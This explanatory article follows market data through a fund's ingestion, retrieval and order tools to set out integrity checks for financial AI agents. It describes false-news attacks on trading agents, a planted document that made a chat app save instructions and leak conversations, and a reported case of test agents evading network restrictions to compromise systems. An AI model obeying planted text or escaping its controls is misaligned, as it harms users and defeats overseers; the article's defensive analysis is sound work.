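# Trust boundaries between market data, knowledge stores and planning agents in financial AI

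## How market data reaches an AI agent's decision

Banks, fund managers and retail investors now use AI agents to research securities and, increasingly, to trade them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps. It fetches information, decides what to do next and can act through other software. Much of that information comes from market data vendors, outside companies that supply prices, reference data, filings, news or analytics under licence. The rest comes from the firm's own files and the open web.

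A firm has good reason to trust some of the data a financial agent uses more than the rest. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The easiest way to find these boundaries in a financial agent is to follow one item of data from the vendor to an order.

### The Alder Foods case

Suppose a fund holds 40,000 shares in Alder Foods, an invented company. At $50 a share, the holding is worth $2 million. A portfolio manager asks the fund's agent whether to cut it. The agent reads the $50 price from a data vendor, a research note in which one of the fund's analysts values the shares at $58 and advises keeping them, and a news report that Alder is recalling one of its best-selling products.

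If the price, the analyst's note and the report of a recall are all right, the agent might sensibly recommend selling 10,000 shares and waiting to learn how large the recall is. But the price could be yesterday's, the analyst could have written the note before a bad quarter, or somebody could have made up the recall. The agent might then reason in exactly the same way and recommend a bad trade.

### Copying data into the knowledge store

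The news item leaves the vendor in a feed, a continuous stream of records, each with a headline, a body, a time stamp and a company code. The fund's software converts the record to the fund's own format, links it to Alder Foods and writes it to the knowledge store, the firm's searchable collection of documents and records. This step, called ingestion, is the vendor-to-store crossing. It is a convenient place for checks because the software handles each record before any model reads it. The software can quarantine a doubtful record until a person has looked at it.

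An annual report may run to 200 pages, too much to give a model for every question, so the software splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. Splitting can separate a passage from information needed to interpret it. A passage from page four of an analyst's note won't include the date at the top of the note unless the software copies it there, and a warning that figures are unaudited can end up in a different passage from the figures.

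A second, smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding. This is a vector, a list of numbers (often a thousand or more), and the model has learned to give passages on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the manager's question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the recall story (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about office leases (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the recall story scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the leases passage scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Retrieval returns the few passages with the highest scores. The score measures only how close the subjects are, so an invented recall story or one from three years ago can score as high as a true, current one.

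In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages fetched at the time of the question. The software places these passages in the model's context, which is all the text the model works from at that moment. This step is the store-to-planner crossing. The planning agent, or planner, is the language model that decides which steps to take and which tools to call. Its context also holds the operator's standing instructions, the manager's question, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The planner receives all of this as one long sequence of text, in which only labels and layout separate the manager's request from a sentence in a news story.

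The planner can sell shares only by writing a tool call, a short structured request that ordinary software carries out. For Alder Foods, the call might name an order tool and give the ticker, the side (sell) and the quantity (10,000). A program or a person can still refuse the request at this planner-to-action crossing.

Most tool calls only fetch something, but even these can do harm. If an agent asks an outside server about the likely effect of selling 40,000 Alder shares, whoever runs that server can infer that the fund may be about to sell them.

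An agent usually repeats this loop several times. In *The hidden economics of AI agents*, Prince describes the sequence from the perspective of a vendor, the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG): the agent understands the question, decides what information it needs, chooses a capability, retrieves the result, reasons over it, and often starts again. A wrong figure from an early round can therefore affect which questions the agent asks later.

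For trading agents in particular, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the whole process as one function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

The input m is a snapshot of the market, with the day's opening, high, low and closing prices, the volume traded and some technical indicators. The input x is all the text, such as news, social media posts and analysts' comments. The action is to buy, sell or hold. The last two values are prices at which a later order closes the position, either to take a gain or to cap a loss. The paper's test agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to a small model, with no multi-step planner. The function still describes larger systems well enough, because their orders also depend on both the numbers and the text, so anyone who can add a sentence to x has some influence over the order.

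### Fetching data live

A stored share price goes out of date within seconds of trading, so an agent does better to request the price from the vendor when a question comes in. Most new connections of this kind use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI agents call data sources and tools run by others. The AI company Anthropic released it in late 2024 and gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its current version.

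The vendor runs an MCP server, and the firm runs a host application that contains the planner and opens a separate client for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, describes the exchange. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. The planner uses the descriptions to choose a tool. The client then sends the call to the server and passes the reply to the planner. For Alder Foods, that could mean one call to find the right share listing and another to get its price.

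This exchange does not involve the knowledge store. FactSet (2025), a financial data company, advertised its MCP server as bringing market data into AI workflows "without warehouses, exports, or manual pipelines". That saves considerable engineering work, but a firm also uses its warehouses and pipelines to compare a new price with yesterday's close or with a second vendor's price. The vendor may well check its data before serving them, but the fund's own ingestion checks never run. The data cross one boundary, from vendor to planner, instead of two, from vendor to store and then from store to planner.

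Since at least its November 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol specification has advised client developers to validate tool results before passing them to the model (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The specification words this as a "should", so developers can choose not to do it. Servers can also publish a schema, a formal description of the structure of their replies, for clients to check against. A schema check catches the word "fifty" where a number belongs, but not a price of 5.00 that should be 50.00.

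Prince explains that LSEG's connector keeps its replies compact by leaving out repeated field names, metadata and formatting that the model does not need for its reasoning. This is a reasonable way to cut costs, since providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word. But a record's date and origin are usually in its metadata, so a fund that wants to check either has to make sure the connector keeps them.

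The two routes can also mix. If the agent fetches Alder's price live, writes a summary and saves the summary to the knowledge store, the price is stored without passing the checks at ingestion. A search next month may return it beside the analyst's note.

### What vendors and brokers offer in 2026

The large vendors have mostly settled on MCP. As of July 2026, LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI* lists connections to Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Amazon Quick, Databricks and customers' own applications. The data include company fundamentals, analysts' estimates and Reuters News, and LSEG plans to add historical share prices. FactSet opened its MCP server to all clients in December 2025, after a trial with 45 firms and more than 800 users. Its nine datasets include global prices. An agent working on Alder Foods might therefore take news from LSEG and the company's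 share price from FactSet.

In February, S&P Global (2026) announced an app that makes its company financials and earnings call transcripts available inside ChatGPT. In July, it began offering customers' agents two kinds of retrieval (S&P Global, 2026). With "deterministic" retrieval, the agent sends a structured query for particular data. With "adaptive" retrieval, the agent asks in ordinary language, and the vendor's service assembles an answer from several datasets. Adaptive retrieval suits broad research, but more of the evidence is selected on the vendor's side of the boundary, where the fund is less able to see why the service returned one figure and not another.

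All three companies describe their data as trusted. Their pages show what they sell but are poor evidence of how safe it is to let an agent act on that data. LSEG is fairly direct about the limits of its role. Prince writes that customers keep control of the model, the prompts, the tools and the context they pass forward.

How to identify the user behind an agent's request is also unsettled. A-Team Insight's *Now the MCP Layer is Commoditised, Are Entitlements the Next Challenge?* points out that licences and internal rules often let one desk see data that another may not, but an agent may send every request from a single service account. Unless each request includes the user's identity, the server cannot tell which desk it came from. The same article found that the use of MCP to send trade instructions, rather than fetch data, was only just beginning.

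Retail brokers have moved quickly to give AI agents access to customer accounts. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents through MCP. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that such an agent can read the account's value, positions, balances and order history, and can buy and sell stocks on its own. It trades from a separate account that the customer funds in advance. In September the company offered its own agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for the earlier version, and that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. If those figures cover the same accounts, that is about 200 transactions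 per account per day, which suggests that the count includes requests for data as well as orders. Customers can require the agent to ask before each trade, but they do not have to. Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let users connect their own agents.

Interactive Brokers, a broker with a more professional clientele, opened its accounts in July to nearly any AI tool that supports MCP (Interactive Brokers, 2026). In the standard arrangement, the agent drafts orders and the client submits each one. Since October, some clients have been able to let the agent trade alone with money they set aside for it. The company restricts this option to individual accounts without borrowing and asks for at least ten trades over two weeks in the standard arrangement first (Interactive Brokers, *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*). It states that it does not review the output of any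 AI platform, and its terms, like Robinhood's, hold the customer responsible for the trades. The broker can therefore inspect the order at the planner-to-action crossing, but it cannot see the news story or stored note behind it.

One sample instruction from Interactive Brokers is to trim any position above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% each morning. Suppose the Alder agent follows this rule for a fund with a $40 million portfolio, 5% of it in Alder. If a misplaced decimal point makes the price arrive as $500 instead of $50, the holding appears to be worth $20 million in a portfolio of $58 million, or about 34%. With nobody reviewing the order, this error alone leads the agent to sell more than three-quarters of the shares, without any false story.

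### How studies count a successful attack

Researchers test such systems by attacking them and reporting an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which an attack changed the outcome. Studies define that change differently, and the differences can be large.

Wang and Saxena first record their agent's decision based on genuine material alone, with the model's randomness setting at zero. They then add the attacker's text and run the agent again with a little randomness, ten times in the main experiments. A run counts as a success if the action or the number of shares differs from the original decision. Changes in the take-profit and stop-loss prices do not count, since randomness alone can move those. The attacker does not have to obtain any particular trade, because Wang and Saxena reason that someone who has bet on a flip beforehand can profit from it. This is true only if the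 attacker can guess the direction of the flip, which they report separately.

Suppose the Alder agent would normally sell 10,000 shares. With a false story added, it sells all 40,000 in three runs out of ten, 12,000 in two runs, and 10,000 in the other five. Wang and Saxena's rule gives a success rate of 50%. A study that counted only complete sales would report 30%, and one that counted only switches between buying, selling and holding would report zero, because the agent sells every time. None of these percentages measures the size of the damage. Each complete sale puts an extra $1.5 million of stock on the market, and each sale of 12,000 shares an extra $100,000.

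## What it means to trust a piece of data

In computer security, a "trusted" component is one that the system relies on, whether or not the component deserves that reliance. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) sorts components into three classes. A trusted component enforces the security policy on the others, so the system is safe only if that component works flawlessly. A benign component holds sensitive permissions but does not enforce the policy, and designers assume that it will break the rules only by accident. An untrusted component has an unknown or suspicious origin, and designers must treat it as deliberately malicious. Shirey uses "trustworthy" for a system whose behaviour somebody can validate, for example by reviewing the code. A fund that calls its news feed trusted is therefore saying only that it relies on the feed, which may not be trustworthy.

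### The boundary and the parts that enforce it

MITRE, an American research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line drawn through a program. Data on one side are untrusted, the program treats data on the other side as trustworthy, and validation lets data cross safely. A program violates the boundary when it mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure. By that definition, the planner's context violates the boundary by design, because it holds the manager's request and a stranger's news story in the same text.

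The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that enforce the security policy. Only a fault inside it should be able to defeat the policy. Its central part is the reference monitor, which permits or refuses each request. The monitor must check every request, resist tampering, and be simple enough for its designers to verify that it enforces the policy.

Suppose the fund lets its agent sell at most 10,000 Alder shares a day without approval. The reference monitor could be a short program in front of the order tool that adds up the day's sales and refuses any order that would exceed the limit. The trusted computing base would include that program, the file containing the limit, the record of the day's sales and the underlying operating system, but not the planner. The monitor would refuse an order to sell 40,000 shares regardless of why the planner issued it. But if the agent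 can also e-mail the fund's broker, it could place orders that bypass the monitor and exceed the limit.

The software that labels data by origin also belongs in the trusted computing base if the monitor uses those labels. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) find in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that current defences under-specify this labelling step. Most designs assume that whatever the user types is trustworthy. If the portfolio manager pastes a paragraph from a chat room into the question about Alder, the system labels that paragraph as the manager's own words.

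### Five properties of trusted data

People who call data "trusted" may mean that it has any one of five properties. Each row of the table describes an invented Alder Foods item that lacks one of these properties and has the other four.

| Property | Meaning | An item that lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | It comes from the source it names | A stranger e-mails the fund a true copy of today's recall notice under the news vendor's name |
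| Unaltered delivery | It arrived as the source sent it | A transmission fault cuts the last paragraph, which was only company background, from the vendor's recall story |
| Accuracy | It is true | The vendor's reporter mistakes a minor soup for one of Alder's best-selling products |
| Currency | It still describes the present | The vendor's price of $50 was right yesterday, but the shares now trade at $44 |
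| Authority | It may tell the agent what to do | A true report of today's recall ends with "holders should sell now" |

Cryptography can establish only where data came from and that they arrived unaltered. With a digital signature, the vendor's computer calculates a code from the record and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. Shirey notes that nobody can verify the origin of data that have changed on the way. The shortened recall story came from the vendor, but the fund can no longer prove it. A signature doesn't show that a record is accurate, since a vendor can sign a record that contains a mistake.

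An accurate price is easy to mistake for a current one. "Alder closed at $50 on Tuesday" will always be true, but "Alder is at $50" may be false within a minute. If the fund's software drops the date from a record, it can turn a true statement into a false one without changing the price.

An instruction can also have authority without being accurate. Suppose the manager writes, "Alder has grown to 8% of the portfolio, so cut it to 5%", when Alder is already at 5%. The manager is entitled to give that order even though the reason for it is wrong. A sensible agent would point out the discrepancy before trading.

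OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, treated a message's origin as proof of its authority. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation*, a list of software vulnerabilities, includes a report published in April 2026 about messages that outside programs send to wake the agent. If the sender had authenticated itself, OpenClaw put the message into the part of the prompt reserved for trusted system text. Authentication identified the sender, but it did not justify treating the message as if the operator had written it.

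### Biba's integrity levels

A system can seldom check directly whether a news story is true, so it often has to judge the story by its source and by who has handled it since. Shirey calls this source integrity, or Biba integrity, after Kenneth Biba. Biba developed the idea in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He focused on who could corrupt data that others depend on, while military security had mostly concerned who could read secrets. One example is a database of transport routes that many people may read but that logistics programs would depend on in a national emergency. The report counts both supplying false data to a program and tampering with the program itself as attacks.

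In Biba's model every program and every data item has an integrity level, written il. The best-known version, the strict integrity policy, has two main rules for a program s and an item o:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

So a program can't read anything below its own level or change anything above it. The low-water-mark policy keeps the rule on changes but lets a program read anything, at a price. After each reading, the program's level becomes

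new il(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

Biba proved that under either policy, no sequence of reads and writes can move information from a lower level to a higher one.

Suppose the fund gives the manager's request and the order tool level 3, its analyst's note level 2 and the vendor's news level 1. The planner starts at level 3. Under the low-water-mark policy, reading the note lowers it to 2 and reading the recall story lowers it to 1, after which it can no longer use the order tool. Under the strict policy, the planner could not have opened either document.

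Biba conceded that the low-water-mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lose access to things it needs just by reading, and only a restart restores its level. An Alder agent that opened one news story could keep researching but could not trade. Some funds would accept that, since the agent could still draft an order for a person to place.

Biba also described a ring policy, under which a program may read anything without losing its level but has to validate what it reads. A plain RAG agent with an order tool works much like this, except that a language model has to do the validating.

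A variant of the low-water-mark policy also lowers the level of whatever the program writes. Biba thought it unsuitable for computer systems because careless programs would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level, but it is clearly useful for an agent's saved notes. *ClawMMU* (2026), which describes a protection system for agent memory, gives each derived item the lowest authority among its inputs. If the Alder agent saves a summary of the analyst's note (level 2) and the recall story (level 1), the summary gets level 1, and an agent that retrieves it next month won't treat it as the analyst's own research.

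### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Biba's rules stop bad data from moving to a higher integrity level, but a business also needs a way to turn outside data into records it can use. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney provided one in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Computer security bodies held a three-day workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

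Clark and Wilson were mainly concerned with fraud and error, and they took two ideas from bookkeeping. The first is that clerks change the ledger only by posting entries in a set form that keeps the books balanced. The second, called separation of duty, is that firms divide the steps of a transaction among several people, so that no one person can both order goods and approve the payment.

In the Clark-Wilson model, the firm's controlled records are "constrained data items". Anything from outside, including whatever a user types, is an "unconstrained data item". Only a certified program, called a transformation procedure, may change a controlled record. When such a program takes unconstrained data, it must turn every possible input into a valid controlled record or reject it. People certify the programs, and the system enforces which users may run which program on which records. Whoever certifies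 a program may not run it. Separate procedures confirm that the controlled records are in a valid state, for example that the fund's count of Alder shares matches its custodian's.

A vendor's message giving Alder's price as $50.00 at 14:32 is unchecked input in this sense. A certified program either writes a price record from it or sends it to quarantine. A price message has few fields, so someone can plausibly certify how the program will treat any such message, but no one can certify a program to sort every possible news story into true and false. Such a program can establish only that the recall story came from this vendor, carries today's date and concerns Alder, so its record of the story is valid even if the recall never happened.

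Security researchers use "endorsement" to mean raising a piece of data's trust label after it passes a stated check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of AI agents, splits each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and endorsement changes only the integrity part. A fund can therefore endorse a figure from its secret trading plan without making the plan less secret.

Recent designs for agent memory keep endorsements narrow or hard to get. In *PerMIT* (2026), a user's confirmation endorses one exact value for one tool. If a manager confirms 10,000 shares for the order tool, that does not cover 40,000. The confirmation lasts as long as the system keeps its copy of the value, so a figure approved on Monday could still count on Friday, after the news has changed. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adapts separation of duty and raises an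 item's authority only when at least two independent parties support it. Parties count as independent if they use distinct authenticated channels or belong to different administrative domains. Two data vendors would meet that test even if both had copied the same mistaken press release.

### Applying both models to the three crossings

When data passes from a vendor to the knowledge store, the ingestion software acts as the certified program in Clark and Wilson's model, and the store should contain only data that the software has accepted. Under Biba's model, a news story also keeps its low integrity level inside the store. When the software splits the story into passages, it has to copy that level to each one, or the planner may later receive a passage whose level is unknown.

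The low-water-mark rule applies when data passes from the store to the planner. As Narisetty and colleagues state it for agents in general, a model that reads untrusted data drops to a lower integrity level and may not then authorise a high-integrity action. They treat the operator's standing instructions and the user's request as high-integrity, and everything else as untrusted, including retrieved documents, tool results and the agent's own saved memory. The planner cannot be one of Clark and Wilson's certified programs, because nobody can certify what a language model will do with every possible input. Its output is therefore unchecked input again, even if every document it read came from the controlled store.

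The planner's request to sell 10,000 shares is therefore unchecked input at the planner-to-action crossing. The order software acts as the certified program there, and it either turns the request into a valid order or rejects it. If the agent proposes trades and a person or a separate program approves them, the fund also has separation of duty.

A live MCP connection bypasses the store, so the fund has to build a certified step into the client that receives the vendor's reply.

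### The argument from vendor reputation

A fund might think all this unnecessary for data from a large, well-known vendor. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The vendor sells its data under licence and has a reputation to protect.
2. The authenticated connection establishes that the data come from the vendor and that nobody altered them on the way.
3. Unaltered data from a reputable vendor are accurate and current.
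4. The planner can safely read accurate, current data without further checks.
5. So the vendor's data may go straight to the planner.

Vendors pass on a lot of text they did not write, such as company filings, press releases and analysts' comments. The authenticated connection identifies the vendor that delivered a sentence, but not necessarily the person who wrote it. A false sentence in a press release about Alder reaches the fund over the same connection as the vendor's own prices.

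Confirming that data came from a vendor doesn't show that it is accurate, even when the vendor produced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two security groups, states, "Authentication establishes origin rather than safety or correctness". A price with a misplaced decimal point can still arrive over a valid connection. The vendor's reputation is a good reason to give its prices more weight than an anonymous post, but it is evidence about the vendor's data in general and can't show which record is wrong.

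The argument also leaves out authority. No data source should be able to give the agent instructions, however good its data, but a planner that reads everything as one text may mistake a sentence in a press release for an instruction. The vendor's MCP server also supplies the tool descriptions the planner uses to choose its next step, so the vendor has some influence over the agent before any prices arrive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers, say that MCP makes tool integration a supply-chain problem because outside parties write and distribute the tools. Preventing the agent from treating data as instructions would not be enough. As *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out, an agent has to read data to make decisions, so hostile data can influence those decisions without looking like an instruction.

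One argument for the shortcut is that checks take money and time, and a share price is useless after an hour of checking. Shirey records security specialist Robert Courtney's rule that one should never spend more on removing an exposure than it would cost to tolerate it. Suppose the fund sells 10,000 Alder shares at $47 because of a false recall story and buys them back at $50, losing $30,000. If one alarming story in 500 is false, acting on such stories unchecked costs an average of $60 per story. A $20 phone call to the company is worth making if it would expose more than a third of the false ones. If one price in 100,000 is wrong and the loss is the same, the average cost is 30 cents per price, which would pay for an automatic comparison with a second source but not for a person's time.

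The reply is a good reason not to check everything by hand. It is weaker against deliberate deception, because the calculation assumes random errors. Someone planting a false story will look for a channel that the fund does not check, and the error rate there may rise above one in 500. On balance, a vendor's reputation justifies letting the planner read the vendor's data as evidence after quick automatic checks, but not letting the data trigger an order by themselves.

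### Treating the model as untrusted

Even with perfect data, the fund would depend on the planner. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it. "Untrusted" here means that the case for the system's safety should make no assumptions about how the model behaves, not that the model is hostile. An operating system similarly has to withstand any request a program makes. A better model may make fewer bad requests, but the daily limit of 10,000 Alder shares should hold whichever model is used as the planner. The paper also generally excludes tools and their outputs from the trusted computing base.

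The paper's main reason is that attackers have repeatedly got past defences inside models, first in image recognition and then in language models, without much extra effort. The paper also analyses eleven real attacks on AI products and finds a failure to control the flow of information in every one. In one, a planted document or website made the ChatGPT app for Mac save malicious instructions among its "memories", and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Outside text had entered a store that the app presumably relied on for the user's own preferences, much as an unchecked news story might enter a fund's knowledge store. The paper argues in hindsight that established principles could have prevented the attacks, but it does not test rebuilt products.

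A firm might instead use a second language model to approve or refuse each request. According to the paper, this is inadequate as the only barrier, because crafted text can manipulate the second model too, and there is no exact specification to check its decisions against.

Others object that capable models will break out of any system built to contain them. The paper discusses a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards off, got around their network restrictions through a shared service for software packages. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper responds that the controls did not cover every route, because the shared service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. This diagnosis seems right, though the incident also shows how hard it is even for a leading laboratory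 to find every route.

The approach has a drawback that Biba would have recognised. When a model combines several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that its output depends on all of them. After an hour of research, nearly everything the Alder agent writes would carry the label of every source it had read, so the labels would no longer distinguish one output from another. The paper treats this as an open research problem, but allows endorsement as a controlled exception if a policy authorises it for a defined purpose.

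The paper doesn't cover how to stop models from inventing facts, flattering their users or deceiving them. It also leaves open how to show that a policy captures what its owners want. Suppose a false recall story leads the planner to sell 10,000 Alder shares, worth $500,000. The reference monitor correctly permits the order because it is within the daily limit, goes through the approved tool and breaks no security rule.

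## Checking vendor data before it is stored

The reference monitor tests only orders, so the fund has to test the data separately. It can do much of this in the ingestion software, which is its certified program in Clark and Wilson's sense. Prices are the easiest data to test because the software can run a fixed series of checks on them.

### Delivery, format, identity and range

The software first confirms that the message came over the vendor's authenticated connection and that nobody altered it on the way. Vendors usually number their messages, so the software should also check for gaps in the numbering. A missing message could be a correction to a price the fund has already stored.

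The next check covers format and units. The record needs a price, a currency, a time and a company code, and its status fields matter as much as the price. *Financial Econometric Analysis at Ultra–High Frequency* (Brownlees and Gallo, 2006) describes, field by field, the records of past trades that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sells. One field shows whether a trade record is correct, and another marks trades that somebody reported late. The NYSE does not guarantee the accuracy of these raw records, so software that drops the status fields loses the exchange's own warnings about them. Units need checking because London share prices usually come in pence, and a fund that reads 3,900 pence as £3,900 overvalues the share a hundredfold.

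The software must then attach the price to the right security. A short ticker may refer to different companies on different exchanges, and one company can have several kinds of share. If Alder Foods also has preference shares at $24, a record labelled only "Alder" could be for either kind of share. The fund needs a standard security code, the exchange and the currency.

A range check comes next. The fund might hold back any Alder price more than 20% from the previous close, which would stop both $5 and $500. The range has to be wide because shares sometimes move 15% in a day, so a price of $45 passes even if it is wrong.

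### Comparing a price with recent prices

A narrower test compares each price with its neighbours. A tick is one record in a market feed, such as a single trade with its time and price. Brownlees and Gallo propose keeping tick i if

|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ(k)| < 3sᵢ(k) + γ

Here pᵢ is the price, and p̄ᵢ(k) and sᵢ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of k neighbouring prices from the same trading day. The mean is a 10% trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme prices to limit the effect of outliers. In quiet periods, a share can trade at the same price many times in a row, which makes the standard deviation zero. The constant γ stops the filter from removing an ordinary one-cent move when this happens.

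Suppose the last 60 Alder prices have a mean of 50.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the fund sets γ at 0.02. The limit is 3 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.08. A price of 50.05 is 0.05 from the mean and passes, while the filter holds a price of 50.30. If the recall turns out to be real and the shares drop to 46, the filter also holds the first genuine price, because it is 4.00 from the mean, or fifty times the limit.

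Brownlees and Gallo tried the filter on 363,527 trades in General Electric shares from April 2002. With k at 60 and γ at two cents, it removed 647 trades, or 0.18%. Raising γ to six cents cut that to 302, while changing k to 40 or 80 made much less difference. Removing the outliers, after some other tidying, reduced the number of apparent price moves of ten cents or more by about a quarter, from 1,122 to 844. But nobody had a list of which prices were wrong. Brownlees and Gallo chose their settings by looking at graphs, and they accept that such methods detect outliers rather than errors. Verousis and ap Gwilym (2010), in *An improved algorithm for cleaning Ultra High-Frequency data*, argue that earlier filters may "overscrub", or remove too much, and that a filter also has to allow for the smallest permitted price change, the price level and its volatility.

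Another problem with using this filter on live data is that it can hold back a valid trade after a sudden price change. Brownlees and Gallo were cleaning old records, so they could take about half of the neighbouring prices from after the tick. For the first trade after a clean drop from 50 to 46, the neighbours would include about thirty prices at each level, with a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of about 2. The limit is then about 6, and the filter keeps the trade. Ingestion software has only the earlier prices, all near 50, so it holds the trade back.

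If held prices don't count as neighbours for later ones, the mean stays at 50 and the filter keeps holding every price near 46. If they do count, each one raises the standard deviation, and with k at 60 the filter holds seven or eight before it accepts the new level. General Electric traded about 16,500 times a day in 2002, and at that rate this would take roughly eleven seconds. But by then the limit has grown to about $4, so a stray price of $53 would pass as well. A faulty feed that repeats the same wrong price would get through in the same way.

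A looser limit doesn't solve this, because the fund would need a limit above $4 to admit the drop to 46 at once, and then every error of less than 8% would also pass. It makes more sense to keep the tight limit and have each failure trigger another check, such as querying a second vendor or checking whether the exchange has halted trading.

The fund also has to decide what the planning agent gets in the meantime. If the software keeps supplying the last accepted price, the agent values the holding at $2 million when it is worth $1.84 million. It would be safer to return a notice that Alder's price is under review.

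### Comparing a price with a second vendor

A second vendor helps most when its errors are independent of the first vendor's. Suppose each vendor gets one price in 100,000 wrong. If the errors are independent, both vendors get the same price wrong only once in ten billion. If half of each vendor's errors come from a source both use, both get the same price wrong about once in 200,000, or 50,000 times as often. Two famous incidents involved shared errors.

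On 3 July 2017, US markets closed early for the Independence Day holiday. At around 6:30 that evening, some financial websites showed Alphabet, eBay and other companies at $123.47 a share, according to Fortune (2017). WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* reported that 24 securities were affected. The prices were test data. A Nasdaq spokesman told Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) that the exchange sent such data every day. This time some outside data providers had displayed it as real, possibly in part because of the early close.

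The providers included Google and Bloomberg's parent company, and Nik Martin of the German broadcaster DW also names Yahoo Finance. A fund that checked its Bloomberg price against Google's could therefore have found two well-known sources agreeing on a wrong price. Nasdaq's own website still had the right prices, and no trades took place at the wrong ones.

A range check would have caught only some of these prices. 9to5Mac reported that $123.47 was 14.3% below Apple's true price, which is within a 20% limit. Fortune reported that Apple's price had appeared to more than double, so the false prices may have changed during the evening. The tick filter would have held a sudden 14% fall, and a comparison across companies would have shown that many had the same price to the cent.

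On the morning of 3 June 2024, a data feed shared by the whole market published faulty price bands, the limits outside which a share may not trade. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) runs the feed, which combines quotes and trades from different exchanges. The NYSE said the bands triggered trading halts, and the CTA suspected that new software was to blame, according to The Stack. The halts affected about 40 stocks (Doherty and Reinicke, 2024). About a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares also appeared at $185.10, against a close of $627,400 the previous Friday (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The NYSE later cancelled all the erroneous trades at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024).

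Most of the damage came from investors who trusted the displayed price. Galik (2024), in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, writes that the tape kept showing a last price of about $185 during a trading halt of nearly two hours. Many small investors placed market orders, which buy at whatever price is available, apparently expecting to pay about that much. The shares reopened at $648,000, and some of those orders helped push the price to $741,971 within 98 seconds. The shares closed at $631,110. Galik runs Interactive Brokers, which now lets AI agents access customer accounts, and was asking the regulator to change its rules. His company had lost $48 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024).

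Any sensible range check would have rejected $185 as a price for Berkshire. A second vendor would not necessarily have helped, because any vendor that took its last price from the tape would have passed on the same figure. If the software had accepted $185 as the latest price, a check against that price would also have held back the real one when trading resumed.

The price bands had the same weakness as a live tick filter. The middle of the band is an average of trades over at most the last five minutes, so after the reopening it rose with the price. The exchanges refused to cancel the purchases above $700,000 because they were inside the bands. Galik proposed mixing the last orderly price from before the halt into the average and reducing its weight to zero over five to ten minutes. A fund could do the same in its own filter, though after a genuine crash the filter would take longer to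 accept the new price.

### Small errors

An error that looks like ordinary trading passes all of these checks. If the vendor reports Alder at 50.05 when the last trade was at 50.00, the price is inside the filter's limit and probably within the difference the fund tolerates between vendors. On 40,000 shares the mistake comes to $2,000, which is unlikely to change the decision.

Other small errors matter more because they are multiplied in later calculations. Suppose the fund's analyst reached the $58 valuation by multiplying earnings of $2.90 a share by 20. If the true figure was $2.75, the valuation should have been $55. No reasonable range check would catch this error, because company earnings often change by far more than 5% from one year to the next. Comparing two vendors might not catch it either, since both may have copied the figure from the same press release. The fund would have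 to check the company's accounts, which is worth doing for a number that drives a valuation but not for every number in the store.

### Splits, dividends and the final decision

A price that fails the comparison with recent values may still be right if the company has split its shares. In a two-for-one split, every holder gets two shares for each old one and the price halves. The fund then owns 80,000 Alder shares at $25, still worth $2 million. Software that updates the price but not the number of shares reports a false loss of $1 million. So before holding back a halved price, the software should look for a split in the vendor's records and, if it finds one, divide the earlier prices by two.

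Dividends have a smaller effect. When Alder's shares start trading without the right to a coming dividend of $0.50, their price tends to fall by about that much. To make the price history comparable, the software multiplies earlier prices by 1 − 0.50/50 = 0.99. It should also keep the original prices, because those are the prices at which the shares traded.

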